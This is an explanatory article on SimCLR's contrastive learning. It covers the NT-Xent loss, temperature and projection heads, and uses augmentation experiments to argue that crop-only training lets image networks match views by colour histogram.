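# Random cropping, colour distortion and the colour-histogram shortcut in SimCLR

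## What does SimCLR train a network to do?

SimCLR is a method for training an image-recognition network on unlabelled pictures. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google Research introduced it in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). The method makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it at random, distorting the colours and sometimes blurring it, and trains the network to give the two copies similar outputs. With cropping alone, the network learned rather weak features. Adding colour distortion improved them sharply, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the crop-only network had been matching crops by colour without learning what the pictures showed.

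### Why train on unlabelled pictures?

Image networks usually learn from pictures that people have labelled with the right answers. ImageNet, which most experiments in this area use, has about 1.28 million training photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. Unlabelled pictures take almost no effort to collect, and some fields have little else. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) names histopathology and astronomy among them. Chen and Hinton (2020), in *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*, followed the example of language models such as BERT, which first train on a large body of plain text and then need only a few labelled examples for a particular job.

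SimCLR can greatly reduce the need for labels. A ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network with about 24 million parameters) trained on only 1% of the ImageNet labels, about 13 pictures per category, names the right category 25.4% of the time. When Chen and colleagues first trained the same network with SimCLR on the whole collection without labels, and then adjusted it on the same 1%, it reached 48.3%.

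Training without labels needs a task whose correct answers come from the images themselves. Earlier researchers trained networks to solve jigsaw puzzles cut from photographs, restore colour to grey photographs, or predict how far a photograph had been rotated. SimCLR trains a network to recognise which two altered copies came from the same original image. This is an agreement objective, a label-free training goal that rewards matching outputs for different versions of the same thing.

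### One step of training

Each training step begins with a random batch of N pictures (4,096 by default). SimCLR applies the random alterations to each picture twice, with fresh random draws each time, to produce 2N altered copies called *views*. Two views of the same picture form a *positive pair*. For any given view, the 2(N−1) views of other pictures are its *negatives*. At the default batch size, each view has one positive partner and 8,190 negatives.

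Every view then passes through the *encoder*, the network that people keep for use after training. If the encoder is a ResNet-50, its output, h, is a list of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the *projection head*, turns h into a list z of 128 numbers. It multiplies h by a matrix, sets the negative entries in the result to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. The training loss is computed from z alone.

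Next comes the scoring. For each view, SimCLR compares its z with the z of all 2N−1 others by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Arrows in the same direction score 1, arrows at right angles 0 and opposite arrows −1. Length drops out, so the network cannot raise a score just by producing bigger numbers. For a view i with true partner j, the loss is

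$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where k runs over all the other views in the batch. Chen and colleagues call this NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy, and it belongs to the family of *contrastive losses*. The fraction is the probability that the network in effect assigns to the true partner in a multiple-choice question with 2N−1 options. If all the options score the same, the partner's probability is 1 in 8,191 and the loss is about 9.0. If the partner takes nearly all the probability, the loss is close to zero. SimCLR averages the loss over all views, counting each pair in both directions, and adjusts the encoder and the projection head together to reduce it.

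The constant τ is the *temperature*, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a view has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 with some negative. At τ = 1 the partner's term in the formula is only 1.5 times the negative's, but at τ = 0.1 it is 55 times as large. With thousands of negatives, a factor of 1.5 leaves the partner's term tiny compared with the sum of theirs. Even if every negative pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the view, the loss at τ = 1 could not fall below about 7.0.

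Temperature also affects how strongly each negative pushes the view away. The push is proportional to the negative's share of the sum, so the negatives most similar to the view push hardest, and a low temperature concentrates the push on them. Chen and colleagues measured how widely trained networks spread their probability over 4,096 candidates. The spread was almost uniform at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 it was equivalent to an even spread over about 90 candidates.

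### What the negatives do

The negatives prevent the network from giving every picture the same z. A loss that rewarded only agreement would allow this, since all pairs would agree perfectly even though the features could be worthless. With negatives, a constant z fails because a view's partner scores no higher than the other 8,190 candidates. Chen and Hinton describe the two forces as attraction between views of the same picture and repulsion between views of different pictures.

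The repulsion is indiscriminate. Nobody has told the method which pictures show the same sort of thing, so two photographs of chairs repel each other just as a chair and a dog do. This sounds damaging for a method meant to produce features that group chairs together, but the numbers are small: in a batch of 4,096 from 1,000 categories, roughly 8 of a view's 8,190 negatives share its category. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, made the point exact for a close relative of NT-Xent that leaves the true partner out of the denominator. They compared it with a version that uses labels to drop same-category negatives, and proved that with C equally large categories the two losses differ by at most

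$$\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

which for 1,000 categories is about 0.007.

That settles the worry about chairs, but it explains less about why the features end up grouping pictures by category, because the bound holds for any division of the pictures into groups of that size. If someone sorted ImageNet into 1,000 equal piles by dominant colour, the loss would be just as close to the version that doesn't push apart pictures in the same pile. The groups the network forms must therefore depend on something else, and the alterations are an obvious candidate.

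### The default alterations

SimCLR's standard recipe starts with a *random crop*. It cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture's area, with a width-to-height ratio between 3/4 and 4/3 of the original's, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The smallest crops from a square photograph are about 28% as wide as the original. Two crops of one picture may therefore show a detail and the whole scene, or two neighbouring patches that don't overlap, and the network has to match them either way. The recipe also flips the crop left to right half the time, which Chen and colleagues found helpful but not essential.

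*Colour distortion* comes next, in two parts. With probability 0.8 the recipe applies colour jitter, a random change of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Then, with probability 0.2, it converts the view to greyscale. A single number s, the strength, sets how far the jitter may go:

| Component of the jitter | Range at strength s | At s = 1 (default) | At s = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness: amount added to pixel values that run from 0 to 1 | −0.8s to +0.8s | −0.8 to +0.8 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
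| Contrast: multiplier | 1−0.8s to 1+0.8s | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Saturation: multiplier | 1−0.8s to 1+0.8s | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Hue: rotation of the colour wheel, in full turns | −0.2s to +0.2s | −0.2 to +0.2 (72° either way) | −0.025 to +0.025 (9° either way) |

At full strength, colour distortion can shift brightness by 0.8, which turns most of a photograph white or black, and rotate hue by 72°, which turns red things yellowish green. SimCLR samples the changes separately for each view, so the two views in a pair rarely have matching colours. A view gets neither jitter nor greyscale 16% of the time, so both views avoid them in only about one pair in 40.

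The last alteration is a Gaussian blur, which the recipe applies half the time. Its width (the standard deviation) is a random value between 0.1 and 2.0 pixels.

### Why the projection head goes in the bin

After training, users of SimCLR discard the projection head and work with h, even though the loss acts directly on z and only indirectly on h. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier trained on h was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than one trained on z. They also found that training the network without a head lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

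Their explanation is that the loss pushes z to discard information about whatever the alterations change, some of which is useful. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of telling cat breeds apart by coat colour. A network that discarded all colour information would do badly at this, but if the head removes most of it, the encoder can keep it. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view through information theory. It proves a lower bound on how much h reveals about the true categories. The bound rises as h and z share less information, provided h stays informative about the training task.

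Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by training small extra networks to predict, from h or from z, how a view had been altered. They added rotations to the alterations for this test. The networks identified which of four rotations had been applied 67.6% of the time from h, but only 25.6% from z, where chance is 25%. This fits the explanation well, but the colour results fit less well. The networks could tell colour views from grey ones 99.3% of the time from h and still 97.4% from z, where always giving the more common answer scores 80%. The head therefore does not remove everything the alterations vary, and the cat-coat story is a simplification.

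### Matching well and learning well

The standard test of the features in h is *linear evaluation*. The tester freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its output using the labelled ImageNet pictures. The classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in h for each category. It cannot build new features, so it succeeds only if the encoder has already arranged the categories in a way that linear boundaries can separate. The protocol is still used where labels are scarce. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) applies it to galaxy images, first training the encoder with NT-Xent and then training a classifier of galaxy shapes on the frozen encoder's output.

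The result depends on which labels the test uses. In Chen and colleagues' linear tests on other datasets, a SimCLR ResNet-50 nearly matched one trained with labels at recognising textures (74.5% against 74.9%) but fell far behind at recognising bird species (37.4% against 53.7%). On ImageNet itself, SimCLR scored 69.3% with a standard ResNet-50 and 76.5% with one four times as wide. The frozen seven-billion-parameter encoder that Siméoni and colleagues later trained without labels reaches 88.4%, against 89.3% for the best encoder in their comparison that learned from images paired with text.

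Most of SimCLR's experiments on individual ingredients used 100 passes through the data, while the headline scores used 1,000. The default recipe scores 64.5% in these shorter runs, which is the baseline for comparing variants.

Linear evaluation and the matching task measure different things. A network matches well if z picks out the partner from a crowd of random other pictures, and any feature will serve that the two views share and the crowd mostly lacks. It passes linear evaluation if h separates the categories people care about. Chen and colleagues report both figures for several versions of the loss:

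| Version of the loss | Matching accuracy | Linear evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, τ = 0.05 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| Cosine similarity, τ = 0.1 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
| Cosine similarity, τ = 0.5 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| Cosine similarity, τ = 1 | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| No normalisation of length, τ = 100 | 92.1% | 57.0% |

The best matcher has the worst features. Matching badly is no virtue either, as the row for τ = 1 shows.

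The training loss can also keep falling within a single run while the features get worse. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small encoders on synthetic images whose generating factors he knew exactly, and measured how well a simple readout recovered those factors from the frozen features. He used LeJEPA, an agreement objective without negatives. In nine of ten runs, the readout improved and then abruptly got worse while the loss kept falling. It is unknown whether SimCLR's loss ever behaves this way, because the network learned nothing when trained with it on those images.

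Chen and colleagues had to stop the network from matching views using information unrelated to the pictures' content. They split each batch across many processors, and a ResNet normally rescales its internal values using their average and variance over the pictures on the same processor. Both views of a picture were on the same processor, so the network could use those statistics to find a view's partner and raise its matching accuracy without improving its features. They prevented this by computing the statistics over all the processors together.

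## What happened when the augmentations were varied?

*Augmentations* are the alterations that produce the views. Chen and colleagues tested SimCLR's augmentations in two experiments on ImageNet. In the first, they trained a separate network on each of seven augmentations and on each pair of them. In the second, they kept the usual setup but varied the strength of the colour distortion, and did the same with a network that learned from labels.

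### One augmentation at a time, then two

Three of the seven augmentations come from the standard recipe: random cropping, colour distortion and Gaussian blur. The other four are cutout, which blanks out a random square of the picture; Sobel filtering, which keeps the edges and discards most of the rest; Gaussian noise; and rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

Testing any of these augmentations without cropping is awkward, because ImageNet photographs come in many sizes and are usually cropped and resized to match. SimCLR normally crops each view separately, so a test of blur alone would be a test of blur plus cropping. Chen and colleagues instead cropped and resized each picture once, used that crop for both views, and applied the augmentation under test to only one of them. In the blur test, the network has to match a picture with a blurred copy of itself. In the crop test, it has to match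 a picture with an enlarged piece of itself. It never has to match two neighbouring patches, which it sometimes has to do in ordinary training.

This asymmetric design lowers the scores. Cropping with colour distortion reaches 56.3% here, against 63.2% when SimCLR applies both augmentations to both views. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the loss but argued that the design should not substantially change the effects of individual augmentations or their combinations.

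The table gives the linear evaluation accuracy, in per cent, for every combination. The row shows the augmentation applied first, and the column shows the one applied second. The diagonal gives the accuracy for a single augmentation.

| First ↓ / second → | Crop | Cutout | Colour | Sobel | Noise | Blur | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 33.1 | 33.9 | 56.3 | 46.0 | 39.9 | 35.0 | 30.2 |
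| Cutout | 32.2 | 25.6 | 33.9 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| Colour | 55.8 | 35.5 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| Sobel | 46.2 | 40.6 | 20.9 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Noise | 38.8 | 25.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Blur | 35.1 | 25.2 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Rotation | 30.0 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 2.6 |

Cropping is the best single augmentation, at 33.1%, and colour distortion alone scores 18.8%. Together they reach 56.3%, more than the sum of their separate scores. No other pair scores within 10 points of that.

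Reversing the order, so that colour distortion comes before cropping, hardly changes the score, which is 55.8%. That makes sense because most of the colour distortion changes each pixel separately. Across all 21 pairs, swapping the order changes the score by less than 2 points in 20, and the typical change is 0.2 points. The exception is colour distortion with noise, which scores 11.4% in one order and 7.5% in the other. Order could well have a real effect here, since colour distortion applied after the noise also distorts the noise.

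The swapped pairs also give a rough check on chance. Chen and colleagues report one score per combination, with no repeated runs or error bars, so their results don't directly show how much a score would change if they trained the same network again. Two orders of the same pair aren't exact repeats, but their scores could hardly agree so well if chance alone moved them by 5 or 10 points. The 23-point gain from adding colour distortion to cropping is far too large to be due to chance.

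After cropping with colour distortion, the next best pairs are cropping with Sobel filtering (about 46%) and cutout with Sobel filtering (about 40%). In all three, one augmentation hides part of the picture and the other changes or removes its colours. This is consistent with the suspicion that colour was the problem, but it isn't strong evidence, because a Sobel filter removes a lot besides colour, including smooth shading.

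Combining augmentations does not always help. Only 12 of the 21 pairs score higher than both of their component augmentations regardless of the order in which they are applied. Adding rotation to cropping lowers the score from 33.1% to about 30%, and adding blur to colour distortion lowers it from 18.8% to about 16.5%. Chen and colleagues write that composing augmentations makes the matching task harder and the features dramatically better. That is a fair description of cropping with colour distortion, but difficulty can't fully explain the results if some additions make the features worse.

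### Good matching, poor features

Networks trained with a single augmentation scored low even though, according to Chen and colleagues, they could do their training task of picking out a view's partner almost perfectly. The network trained with SimCLR's full recipe learned much better features but found the partner 87.8% of the time.

Most of the single augmentations leave the copy easy to match to the original. A blurred copy has nearly the same colours in the same places, and a colour-distorted copy has its outlines in the same places. A network can therefore bring the loss down by comparing such pairs position by position, without learning anything about dogs or chairs.

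Cropping is harder to explain. Matching was still almost perfect and the features were still poor. The network can't have matched the views by comparing pixels position by position, because the pixels no longer line up when one view is an enlarged piece of the other. The poor features suggest that it didn't rely on a notion of the object either, such as knowing that an ear belongs to the dog in the wider view. The two views must therefore have had something else in common that was easy to find.

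Chen and colleagues make this observation in one sentence and don't report the matching accuracy for each combination of augmentations. Those figures would show whether colour distortion makes matching crops much harder, and whether matching stays easy with rotation, which doesn't improve the features.

### How large is the effect in ordinary training?

The 33.1% for cropping alone comes from the lopsided design, which probably makes cropping look worse than it is in normal use. Zhao, Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with augmentations on both views in *What makes instance discrimination good for transfer learning?* (2020). They used MoCo v2, a contrastive method much like SimCLR except that it keeps a long queue of negatives from earlier batches. Starting from left-to-right flips, they added one augmentation at a time and trained a new network for 200 passes through ImageNet at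 each stage. They did the same with supervised networks, which learn from labels.

| Augmentations | MoCo v2 (no labels) | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 6.4% | 70.9% |
| Adding random crops | 53.0% | 77.5% |
| Adding colour jitter | 62.7% | 77.4% |
| Adding greyscale | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Adding blur | 67.5% | 77.3% |

Cropping without colour distortion scores 53.0% in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 20 points above the 33.1% in Chen and colleagues'. Adding jitter and greyscale raises the score by 13.4 points, compared with 23.2 in Chen and colleagues' asymmetric design. The asymmetry may not account for the whole difference, because Zhao and colleagues also trained for longer, used crops that covered at least 20% of the picture instead of 8%, and set the jitter to about half of SimCLR's full strength. But the size of the colour effect clearly depends on the set-up, and treating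 33.1% as the normal score for contrastive training without colour distortion overestimates what colour distortion adds.

In the MoCo v2 column, adding crops to flips raises the score by nearly 47 points, several times the gain from then adding colour distortion.

### Turning the colour distortion up

To test the effect of strength, Chen and colleagues returned to the normal design, with cropping and colour distortion on both views. They varied the colour jitter from one eighth of the default strength to the full default, then added blur. They also tried AutoAugment, a set of augmentations found by an automated search for what works best in supervised training.

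| Augmentations (with cropping) | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Colour strength 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| Colour strength 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| Colour strength 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Colour strength 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Colour strength 1, plus blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment | 61.1% | 77.1% |

SimCLR improves by 3.6 points from the weakest colour jitter to the strongest, and by another 1.3 when blur is added. The supervised network gets slightly worse at each of these steps.

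The 3.6-point rise is smaller than the 23 points in the pairwise experiment partly because the strength setting controls only the jitter. SimCLR still converts 20% of views to greyscale at every strength, so 32% of positive pairs have one grey view and one coloured view, which the network can't match by hue. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, greyscale added 3.7 points even on top of jitter. The strength experiment has no run with the colours left alone, so the 59.6% score at the weakest setting comes from a recipe that already alters colour quite a lot. The experiment also doesn't test brightness, contrast, saturation and hue separately, but a later rerun of SimCLR did.

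There are no repeated runs here either, but another of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes close to providing them. They compared two rules for setting the learning rate (how far each training step changes the network) at several batch sizes. The rules give the same value at a batch size of 4,096, so they trained the same configuration twice at each of four training lengths. The two scores differ by 0.1 to 0.3 points at each length. By that standard, the overall rise is reliable, but the 0.6-point difference between half and full strength is much less certain.

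Chen and colleagues tested colour jitter only up to strength 1. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) varied it from 0.125 to 2.5 in the MoCo framework. ImageNet accuracy rose until the strength was about 1 and then fell, so SimCLR's default is roughly the best setting. They also varied the smallest allowed crop. Accuracy was highest when it covered 20% of the picture, and SimCLR's limit of 8% could lower accuracy by more than a percentage point. They explain these results by proposing that good views share the information a later task needs and as little else as possible. Weak augmentation leaves too much other information in common, and very strong augmentation removes information the task needs.

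The benefit of strong colour distortion also seems to shrink as the rest of the system improves. In *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, which introduced MoCo v2, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) adopted SimCLR's projection head and blur, but not its stronger colour distortion, because it brought diminishing gains on their better baselines. They give no figures for this, but the gain from blur shrank similarly, from 2.8 points on the original MoCo to 1.1 once they had added the new head.

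### The same distortion with labels

Over the range in which SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.5%, the supervised network's fell from 77.0% to 75.4%. SimCLR's gain therefore can't be explained by colour distortion being good for image networks in general, because the supervised network should then have improved too.

Supervised and contrastive training use augmentation differently. In supervised training, the labels determine which features are worth keeping. Red cars and blue cars have the same label, so a network that relies on paint colour to recognise cars makes mistakes, which training corrects. Lemons and limes have different labels, so keeping colour helps the network tell them apart. Colour distortion makes the pictures more varied while leaving their labels unchanged, but strong distortion removes information that would have helped the network predict those labels.

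SimCLR has no such outside standard, so the network can match two views by any feature they share. The augmentations determine which features those are, so changing them changes the task. If no augmentation alters colour, a network that matches by colour is doing the task correctly. The contrast between the two columns supports this general account well. It is weaker evidence for the colour histogram in particular, since any easy colour cue that survives cropping would produce the same pattern.

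The results for AutoAugment also fit this account. It gives the best supervised score, 77.1%, but with SimCLR it does worse than plain cropping with half-strength colour distortion. Similarly, *On the Importance of Hyperparameters and Data Augmentation for Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that ready-made policies such as RandAugment, a simpler relative of AutoAugment, worsened results on most of the datasets it tested with SimSiam, a method that matches views without using negatives. These policies are not always harmful, since Tian and colleagues improved their features by adding RandAugment to colour jitter and blur. Such policies may do little harm when added to heavy colour distortion, but work poorly in place of it.

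The claim that colour distortion actually *hurts* supervised training is weaker than the 77.0% and 75.4% suggest. Those networks trained for only 90 passes through the data, and heavier augmentation generally takes longer to pay off. Chen and colleagues report longer runs in an appendix, for a standard ResNet-50 and for one four times as wide:

| Augmentations | Standard, 90 passes | Standard, 500 passes | Standard, 1,000 passes | Wide, 90 passes | Wide, 500 passes | Wide, 1,000 passes |
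|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop only | 76.5% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| Crop and colour | 75.6% | 76.5% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Crop, colour and blur | 75.3% | 76.7% | 76.4% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.3% |

After 500 passes, the standard network does slightly better with colour distortion and blur than without. The wide network does slightly better with them at every training length. The 75.2% after 1,000 passes doesn't fit a clear pattern, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether it is due to chance. Strong colour distortion therefore changes a supervised network's accuracy by about a point in either direction, depending on the network's size and how long it trains. Zhao and colleagues' supervised scores vary even less, staying between 77.3% and 77.7% once cropping is in place. The two kinds of training still differ, in that colour distortion gives a large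 gain in contrastive training and roughly none in supervised training.

All these supervised scores come from ImageNet, the task the networks were trained on. Colour distortion seems to help supervised networks a little on other tasks. When Zhao and colleagues moved their supervised networks to object detection, which means finding objects and drawing boxes around them, adding jitter and greyscale raised the score on one standard dataset from 45.5 to 46.4. Chen and colleagues found that supervised networks with strong augmentation and longer training did significantly better on some other datasets, despite gaining nothing on ImageNet. They changed the augmentation and the training length together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

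## How could colour alone match two crops of the same picture?

Chen and colleagues suspected that the network trained on crops alone had matched them by their *colour histogram*, which counts the pixels in each colour range, regardless of their position. Crops of one picture mostly have similar histograms and different pictures have different ones, so a network could pair crops by comparing histograms. Showing that trained networks do this takes separate evidence, although *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives examples in which a picture's nearest neighbours in MoCo's features share its colours but not its category.

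### Why a crop keeps the histogram

Long before SimCLR, Swain and Ballard (1991) proposed in *Color Indexing* that robots recognise familiar objects by their colour histograms. Moving an object across the picture, or turning it in the picture plane, leaves its histogram unchanged. Changing the viewing angle or distance, or covering part of the object, changes the histogram only slowly. They compared 32 images with a database of 66 objects. The right object ranked first for 29 images and second for the other three. About 200 distinct colours were enough to tell a large number of objects apart.

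Cropping a picture changes the proportions of its colours, whereas enlarging the crop to the standard size barely affects them and flipping it doesn't affect them at all. The size of the change depends on the size of the crop and on how well the colours are mixed. Suppose a photograph consists of 100 equal patches, 50 of them green, scattered at random. In a crop that covers half the photograph, the green share typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points. In a crop that covers 8%, SimCLR's minimum, it typically differs by about 17. Real photographs have larger blocks of colour, so the differences will often be larger. However, two crops that each cover more than half of a picture must overlap, and sharing pixels makes their histograms more similar.

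Chen and colleagues illustrate this with histograms for several crops of two photographs. Without colour distortion, crops of the same photograph have similar histograms, which make the two photographs easy to tell apart. With distortion, even crops of the same photograph have very different histograms.

The plots pool each pixel's red, green and blue values, so they aren't quite colour histograms. A pure red pixel and a pure blue one look the same in them. A network receives the three channels separately, so it has more information than the plots show. But two photographs aren't enough to establish that histograms would identify a crop's partner among 8,191 candidates.

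Picking out one crop among about 8,000 takes about 13 bits of information, or the answers to 13 independent yes-or-no questions, since 2¹³ is 8,192. Four independent colour measurements would be enough if each could reliably distinguish ten levels, because they would give 10,000 combinations. Photographs aren't spread evenly over these combinations (many are mostly green and brown), so a network would need more than four measurements. A colour histogram can supply them. Swain and Ballard estimated that with 100 bins and a fairly loose standard for a match, a single object takes up about 3 hundred-billionths of the space of possible histograms. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure because real histograms cluster too.

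### How a network could compute a histogram

A convolutional network such as a ResNet slides small filters across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the nearby values at each position. Suppose a few layers of these filters produce a unit that responds to orange and gives zero for everything else. Its average response over the whole picture is roughly the share of the picture that is orange. A set of these units, one for each colour, gives a colour histogram.

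Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learnable Histogram*, worked out the arithmetic. Their histogram is soft, meaning that a value between two bins counts partly towards each. A value x adds the following amount to a bin with centre μ and width w:

$$\psi(x)=\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{|x-\mu|}{w}\right\}$$

With bins centred at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and a width of 0.2, a value of 0.65 adds 0.75 to the bin at 0.6 and 0.25 to the bin at 0.8. Each step of the calculation is simple. A filter one pixel wide subtracts the bin's centre, μ, from the value, x, and the next step takes the absolute value. A second filter rescales the result and subtracts it from 1. Negative values are then set to zero, and the results are averaged over all positions. A ResNet has no absolute-value step, but it can compute |x − μ| by adding the outputs of two units that set negative values to zero, one fed with x − μ and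 the other with μ − x. Wang and colleagues applied their layer to category scores, but the arithmetic would be the same for colours.

SimCLR's encoder already performs the last step. Chen and colleagues take h immediately after the ResNet averages each of its final 2,048 responses over the whole picture, so h has more than ten times the dimensions needed for 200 colour bins. The network would only have to carry the colour responses through its intermediate layers without distorting them.

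This shows that the network could easily compute a histogram, but not that training will lead it to do so. Wang and colleagues fixed most of the weights in their layer so that it remained a histogram, and the results on their tasks got worse when they let training adjust all the weights.

### A worked example

This example uses two photographs and a colour histogram with three bins: warm colours (purple, red, orange and yellow), greys, and cool colours (green and blue). Photograph A shows an orange fox on a grey rock with a strip of blue sky. Photograph B shows a boat on a blue sea under grey clouds. Each photograph gives two crops, and each crop's histogram serves directly as its z, the list of numbers that goes into SimCLR's loss.

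| View | Warm | Grey | Cool | Cosine similarity to A's first crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first crop | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 | – |
| A, second crop | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| B, first crop | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B, second crop | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| A, second crop after distortion | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

At a temperature of 0.1, each similarity is multiplied by ten before it goes into the exponential. Without distortion, the loss for A's first crop is

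$$-\log\frac{e^{9.87}}{e^{9.87}+e^{4.04}+e^{4.94}}\approx 0.01$$

Guessing among three candidates would give a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. Three numbers that contain nothing about foxes or boats are almost enough to solve the task, so there is little left to gain from learning what the pictures show. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) describes colour distribution and object class as competing features when cropping is the only augmentation.

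Now suppose SimCLR rotates the hues of A's second crop by 72°, the most it allows. The orange fur turns green and the blue sky turns purple, while the grey rock stays grey. The warm and cool shares swap places, which gives the last row of the table. The partner's similarity falls from 0.99 to 0.46, lower than that of B's second crop, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{4.57}}{e^{4.57}+e^{4.04}+e^{4.94}}\approx 1.11$$

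This is no better than guessing. Converting the second crop to greyscale raises the loss further, to 1.67, because all its pixels move into the grey bin and its histogram becomes (0, 1, 0). A network that used these three numbers would be confidently wrong, and training would push it to stop relying on them.

The example is much easier than real training because it has two negatives instead of 8,190. If half of those 8,190 had the same histogram as B's first crop and the other half had the same histogram as its second, the loss without colour distortion would be about 3.75, compared with 9.0 for guessing. A real batch would also contain other mostly orange photographs, which a three-bin histogram couldn't distinguish from A. The network would need finer bins, or another way to exaggerate small differences between histograms, to match crops almost perfectly.

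### What each distortion does to the histogram

Hue rotation is only one part of colour distortion. SimCLR's *data_util.py* (2020), the file with the augmentation code, applies the four jitter steps in random order and clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1 after each step.

| Distortion | What it does to the histogram | What survives, apart from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Slides all three channels up or down by the same amount | The shape of each channel's histogram and the differences between channels |
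| Contrast | Squeezes or stretches each channel around its own average | The average colour |
| Saturation | Moves colours towards grey or away from it | Each pixel's hue and the largest of its three values |
| Hue | Rotates all hues by the same angle | Greys, and the angles between hues |
| Greyscale | Merges colours that are equally light | The histogram of light and dark |

Changing a picture's brightness and contrast leaves its overall tint in place, so a network could still match crops by tint. TensorFlow, the software library SimCLR's code uses, changes contrast by multiplying each value's distance from its channel's average by a set factor, so the average doesn't change. The brightness step then shifts all three channel averages by the same amount. If a picture's average red is 0.2 higher than its average green, it is still 0.2 higher after both steps, unless the cut-off alters the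 values.

In principle, a network could undo any shift or stretch by subtracting each channel's average and dividing by the channel's spread, which would always give the same histogram. Only the cut-off permanently destroys information. For example, if brightness increases by 0.8, every value above 0.2 becomes exactly 1, and no later calculation can tell those values apart.

Changing saturation and hue alters the tint but leaves much of the light and dark pattern. TensorFlow's *adjust saturation op* multiplies how vivid each pixel is without changing its hue or its largest value. *tf.image.adjust_hue* rotates every hue by the same angle, which changes only the middle one of a pixel's three values, although the largest may move to a different channel. Hue changes would therefore hardly show up in Chen and colleagues' pooled plots, so the differences in those plots after distortion must come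 mostly from the other steps.

The steps complement one another because brightness and contrast changes disturb the distribution of light and dark, while hue and saturation changes disturb the tint. Greyscale removes the tint completely. Converting every view to greyscale would most thoroughly stop a network from matching views by hue, but as *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out, this isn't common practice, because many later tasks need colour. Greyscale conversion would also leave the histogram of light and dark unchanged.

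Other colour cues may be harder to remove. Swain and Ballard's histograms were sensitive to changes in lighting, which alter a picture's colours much as jitter does. *Color Constant Color Indexing* addressed this by using histograms of the ratios between neighbouring pixels' colours, which lighting affects relatively little. SimCLR's original brightness step adds an amount to every value, which changes these ratios. The later version in the same code multiplies every value instead, which preserves the ratios except where values are clipped. A network could in theory use the ratios to match crops, though a histogram of them takes more computation than a plain one.

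### How often the cue survives

In about one pair in 40, neither view gets jitter or greyscale. In a batch of 4,096 pictures, that leaves about 105 pairs with their colour histograms intact apart from the effect of cropping. Greyscale doesn't harm the histogram of light and dark, so that histogram survives whenever neither view gets jitter, which happens in 4% of pairs, or about 164 per batch.

In 64% of pairs, both views get jitter, with separate random draws. On average, their brightness shifts then differ by 0.53, where the full range from black to white is 1, and their hue rotations differ by 48°. Some of these pairs happen to draw similar changes and remain easy to match by colour. For most, a plain histogram is unreliable for matching, and a network that relies on it will often match a view to a negative instead of its true partner.

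The pairwise experiment disrupted the colour cue less, because it distorted only one of the two views. If Chen and colleagues kept the default probabilities there, 16% of pairs still had matching colours. Adding colour distortion to cropping still raised the score by 23 points. For the features to improve, the cue apparently only has to become unreliable enough that the network gains by learning something else as well.

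### When colour fails without any distortion

Cropping can make the two histograms differ too. One small crop may contain only the fox's fur while the other contains mostly sky. In the worked example, a crop with the histogram (0.12, 0.33, 0.55) gives a loss of 1.11 whether the colours come from a hue rotation or from the sky. Such pairs are most likely in photographs with large regions of distinct colour, such as a beach below a blue sky, and least likely in those with the same mixture of colours throughout, such as a forest floor.

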